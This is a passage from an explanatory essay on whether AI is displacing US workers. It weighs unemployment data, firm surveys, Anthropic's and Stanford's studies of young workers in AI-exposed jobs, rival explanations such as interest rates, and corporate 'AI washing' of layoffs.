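That is enough to raise unemployment. When as many people enter unemployment as leave it, the unemployment rate equals *s* / (*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one each month. If *s* is 1% and *f* is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8% even with no additional layoffs.

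Kaymak's finding is consistent with Anthropic's if the extra unemployment is below the one point that Anthropic's method can detect. It is harder to reconcile with the Stanford figures, but the two groups in those figures differ by only 0.08 points, so another way of ranking occupations could easily reverse their order. At least one study finds an effect, but the studies rule out a large one so far.

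### What employers report

Asking firms directly avoids the problem of measuring exposure. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which Fortune summarises, drew on four surveys and found that more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had no effect on their employment over the previous three years. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, 5% of firms report any effect, and as many report gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had rearranged people's tasks without changing their employment, hours or earnings.

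However, the share of firms reporting an effect can differ from the share of jobs affected. Large companies are more likely to use AI, and one bank that stops hiring graduates can matter more than a hundred restaurants that change nothing. Managers may also fail to count vacancies they never opened. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were clearest where firms merged roles or avoided hiring. Many firms also have little to report yet, since the Census Bureau estimates that only about 20% of firms use AI. The surveys are reassuring about the past three years, but they can't show what will happen when the other 80% adopt it.

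### McCrory's explanation

In July 2026 McCrory published an essay on X drawing together 18 months of Anthropic's research. He wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was low, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and people weren't changing occupations faster than before, according to a summary of the essay in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

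He also updated the March comparison with newer government data. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate still showed no rise in unemployment relative to less exposed workers.

McCrory says that AI hadn't raised unemployment, despite improving so fast, mainly because its abilities are "stubbornly jagged". It is excellent at one task and poor at the next, so it still needs supervision. His evidence comes from how people use Claude. Those who know their field well succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes a mistake. People who have used it for six months treat it more as a thought partner and get better results. He argues that experience wouldn't make this difference if AI were good enough on its own.

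The argument explains why skilled workers have kept their jobs, but it is less reassuring for people who have yet to develop skills. An employer who finds that experts get the most out of Claude has a reason to give it to them and hire fewer beginners. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young workers had weakened in roles highly exposed to AI, though he found it hard to separate AI's effect from those of higher interest rates, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic.

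By his figures, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. That is still well below the 3.7% a year that Amodei's scenario of 20% unemployment would require even if the economy did not grow.

McCrory then forecast that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". He was less sure about the longer run. If AI begins to automate innovation, he wrote, standard economic models allow for explosive change, although tasks that resist automation could slow it. Lichtenberg saw Anthropic as publicly straddling two positions. The two positions conflict less if McCrory was describing the present and the coming year, and Amodei was describing 2030. McCrory's findings deserve some extra trust because they made his own chief executive's warnings look premature.

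### The figures at the end of 2026

Both sides could cite the November jobs report, published on 4 December. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0%, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", because an economy near full employment has few people left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck with little hiring and little firing.

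The loss of 6,000 jobs means very little by itself, because a monthly change must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official release for October. November's losses were also mostly in non-office jobs, with 31,000 in leisure and hospitality alone. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October, when the sector should have lost jobs if AI were already replacing workers in those professions on a large scale.

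The unemployment rate could also hide displacement because it excludes people who leave the labour force. The rate fell partly because the labour force shrank, by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. But even if all 1 million had given up looking for work because of AI, rather than retiring or going back to college, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier and well below 10%.

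Slow hiring is a more serious concern. Employers added only 48,000 jobs a month on average in the year before October. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment, which Kaymak also found. But high interest rates and inflation also discourage hiring, including at firms that have never used AI.

Sacks had relied on the same kind of figures in May 2026, citing 4.3% unemployment and a 15% rise in software job postings. The unemployment rate was accurate and has since fallen, but it is weak evidence about AI for the reasons already given. The rate was equally weak evidence in December 2025, when it was at a four-year high and Sacks was calling AI job losses a hoax.

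Job postings for software developers are better evidence, because programmers are the most exposed workers in Anthropic's ranking, with Claude covering 75% of their tasks. If AI were eliminating an occupation, it would probably start with theirs. SIEPR cites data from the job site Indeed showing that these postings grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026.

Still, a job posting may not lead to a hire, and it may ask for ten years' experience. Also, if postings have fallen by half, a 15% rise brings them back to only 58% of their old level. Data for the whole economy are less favourable to Sacks. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September, down from 40% in July.

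### Why 4% now doesn't settle 2030

Low unemployment is evidence against Amodei's forecast, because some displacement would be more likely to show by now if mass displacement were coming by 2030. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 20% chance in May 2025 and thought that, if it was right, visible displacement was equally likely to begin at any time in the following five years. Eighteen of those sixty months have passed without it, so by Bayes' rule that person would now give the forecast about a 15% chance. The drop would be larger for someone who had expected a steady build-up from the start, and very small for someone who expected a late rush, as Amodei did when he described companies switching to AI almost overnight.

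Unemployment could still reach 10%, the lower end of Amodei's range, by May 2030. It would have to rise from 4% by about 0.14 points a month. It rose faster in the Great Recession, from 5% to 10% in roughly two years. Reaching 20% would take a rise of 0.38 points a month for three and a half years, nearly twice the pace of the Great Recession, and becomes less plausible with each month that unemployment stays stable.

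A late rush of job losses would probably give some warning. If Amodei is right about the order of events, the damage should appear first in hiring, which is the weakest part of the 2026 figures.

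## Are entry-level workers already losing jobs to AI?

A firm can cut its junior jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 40 junior analysts who each move up or leave after two years, so it hires 20 new ones a year. If it starts hiring only 10 a year, it will have 20 junior analysts two years later. The people it would otherwise have hired may never appear in the unemployment figures, and there are too few beginners to change national totals much. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample behind the best-known study of the question.

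That study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They say it describes a pattern and does not show that AI caused it.

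### The payroll records

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The economists use only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a client isn't mistaken for a change in employment. This leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. About 30% of job titles are missing, and the economists fill them in from the same worker's other records where possible.

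They then sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using task scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, while the least exposed includes cleaners, landscapers and warehouse labourers.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. But the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment among workers aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This makes a simple slump in demand a less likely explanation for the decline among young workers, since a shortage of accounting work, for example, should hurt accountants of all ages.

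The fall came from firms hiring fewer young workers, which fits McCrory's remark that such hiring had weakened in exposed roles. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay has hardly changed with exposure. That is a little surprising if employers want fewer beginners, although wages often adjust slowly and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

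### What a 19% shortfall means

In a simplified example, exposed jobs and other jobs each employ 1,000 young workers in November 2022. By June 2026, exposed jobs employ 890 and other jobs employ 1,100. Exposed employment is therefore 210, or 19%, below the 1,100 it would have reached had it kept pace. Only 110 jobs, or 11% of the original 1,000, have disappeared, and the other 100 were never added. The shortfall would also be 19% if exposed employment had stayed at 1,000 while other employment grew to 1,235, even though no jobs would have been lost.

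The measure can also count the same person twice. A graduate who can't get a job in marketing and becomes a care worker lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. The overall number of workers aged 22–25 in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, so a large part of the change was in which jobs young people held.

### Automating and augmenting

The economists used Anthropic's Economic Index to test whether the way people use AI makes a difference. For each occupation, the index gives the shares of Claude conversations that count as automation and as augmentation. They tested both shares together, along with the occupation's overall use of Claude.

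Only automation was associated with a clear fall in employment among young workers. An increase in automation of one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, was associated with a fall of about 10% at ages 22–25, about 4% at ages 26–30 and less than 1% above age 40. With more recent Claude data, the fall for the youngest workers was about 8%. Augmentation was associated with no significant fall among the young and a gain of about 2% at ages 41–49.

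Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and bad at tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The age pattern is good evidence for an effect of AI, because higher interest rates would not obviously hit the jobs that people automate with Claude and spare the jobs where Claude helps them. But it isn't proof, because people tend to automate routine work, and firms may have been cutting routine junior work anyway.

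### How the estimate has changed

The first version of the study headlined a 13% relative decline and the November 2025 version 16%. It would be easy to read 13, 16 and 19 as a steady worsening, but the last figure measures something else. The earlier two came from comparing workers within the same firm. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected employment) = *α* + *β* + *γ*

where *α* is the firm's usual number of young workers in an exposure group, *β* is anything that affects all of its young workers that month, such as a lost contract, and *γ* is the remaining change in the group, compared with the least exposed one. If a bank cuts all its young staff by 10%, *β* absorbs the whole cut and *γ* is zero.

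The 19% comes from a simple comparison that does not adjust for differences between firms. By that measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. But the within-firm estimate has weakened since the economists improved their matching of occupations and filled in missing job titles. With the least restrictive choice of firms, it is now about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the next. With the strict choice used in August 2025, it is about 5% for the most exposed group, less than half its earlier size, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The figure for the second group has held up, at about 12%. The smaller estimate for the most exposed group weakens the case that AI is the cause, since one would expect that group to be hit hardest.

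### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

The economists also tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22–25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | Yes |
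| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | No |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the decline in job postings. Both are economists at Google, which, like Anthropic, sells AI. They point out that the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and that postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT. In the two occupations they examine, software engineering and customer service, almost half the decline came before the end of June 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then. Postings for junior and senior jobs also fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to explain if AI is mainly replacing beginners.

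They add that, because workers age, a general hiring freeze can look like a cut specific to young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, its 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and that adjusting for rates barely changes the gap. They concede that their measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of rates on office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. Ageing explains why a hiring freeze shows up among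 the young, but not why the freeze was deeper in exposed jobs.

Over-hiring after the pandemic explains part of the fall but not most of it. For young workers, the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 or so left the most exposed jobs below their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed. Leaving out computer occupations, which were the most notorious for over-hiring, hardly changes the result.

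Other critics think the trouble started too early to blame on AI. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, so "it's something else". Frank, Sabet and colleagues also find an earlier start in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). The Stanford economists accept that the trends differed earlier, but say exposed jobs had merely returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The early start shows that something besides AI was at work in 2022, but it doesn't explain why the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026.

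Remote work is another possible cause, since it may make beginners harder to train. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. But when the Stanford team ran Lambert and Schindler's test on ADP's records, the effect of AI grew and the effect of remote work shrank. Because the two datasets gave opposite results, neither is strong evidence.

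Education is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the gap. It might be a separate cause, for example if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. Or it might be part of how AI reduces employment, if AI replaces what people learn at university. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since updated) provides some evidence against a separate cause. In the occupations where AI exposure had risen most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% between early 2023 and early 2026. The fall was larger, about 15%, among those without a bachelor's degree, which a problem with graduates wouldn't explain.

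The result may also apply less well outside ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Those are the office jobs Amodei was talking about. In education, health and public administration, the survey found that more exposed young workers did better than less exposed ones.

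### Other data, other designs

The best replication comes from the US Census Bureau. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used government records that link workers to employers, and compared industries within states instead of occupations. Employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, while employment in less exposed ones stayed stable. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy, which only partly supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument.

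Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing supports a link between the two, but one objection is that companies couldn't have put AI to work so fast. Some managers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, since leaving a vacancy open requires no new software, but nobody has shown that this happened. Some of the trends had also shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

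Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied firms that adopted AI rather than occupations that AI might affect. They used online résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. They compared junior employment at adopters with junior employment at other firms, and with senior employment at the same firms. In the paper's 2025 version, junior employment at adopters fell by 7.7% or 12% from early 2023, depending on the comparison. Junior hiring fell by 22%, and dismissals contributed little to the drop in employment.

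This design avoids having to guess which occupations AI can affect. Its weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that has already decided to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to hire an AI integrator, in which case that decision would explain both the adoption and the smaller number of juniors.

Swedish data also show employers cutting back more by not hiring than by firing. According to ProMarket, the change in departures among 22–25-year-olds at highly exposed employers was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. Swedish employment protection follows a last-in-first-out principle, which limits employers' choice of whom to dismiss. American law has no such general rule, but the American studies found a similar pattern.

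Together, these studies make it likely that AI has already left some young people without a first office job. The number is much less certain, because estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to about a fifth and depend heavily on the data and adjustments used.

### Layoffs and "AI washing"

Public argument has centred on layoffs, which are easier to count. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 4,950 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job turnover shows that American employers lay off or discharge between 1.5 and 2 million people in a typical month, so companies blamed AI for about three in every thousand layoffs and discharges.

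Sacks thinks that even this small number is inflated. On *All-In* in May 2026, he and his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya argued that technology companies had hired too many people after the pandemic and were now using AI as cover for layoffs, which Sacks called "AI washing", according to Shortform (2026). Another host, Jason Calacanis, replied that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had explicitly cited AI as the reason, but Sacks's complaint is that such statements are unreliable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees with Sacks. He told a podcast that essentially every large company was overstaffed by at least 25% and now had a "silver bullet excuse", as Fortune (2026) reported. Even Sam Altman, whose company sells the technology, said that some firms were AI washing, though he also expected real displacement, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*.

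The monthly figures give Sacks some support. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's abilities can't explain that drop. A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total, and an executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting that the company hired too many people.

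Over-hiring becomes a weaker excuse each year, though. If a company has 25% more staff than it needs and a tenth of them leave each year, it can eliminate the excess in a little over two years by not replacing them. A company still overstaffed in 2026 because of 2021 must have gone on hiring people it didn't need. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm raised a third possibility in April, that companies may cut jobs to pay for AI even where AI can't do the work. In that case AI would cause the layoffs without having replaced anyone.

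More importantly, the count of 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which are the changes that research on young workers has found. AI washing can't inflate the number of graduates companies didn't hire, because companies don't announce it. Goldman's own model, which doesn't rely on what companies say, put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026, more than twice the monthly average of layoffs that companies had blamed on AI.
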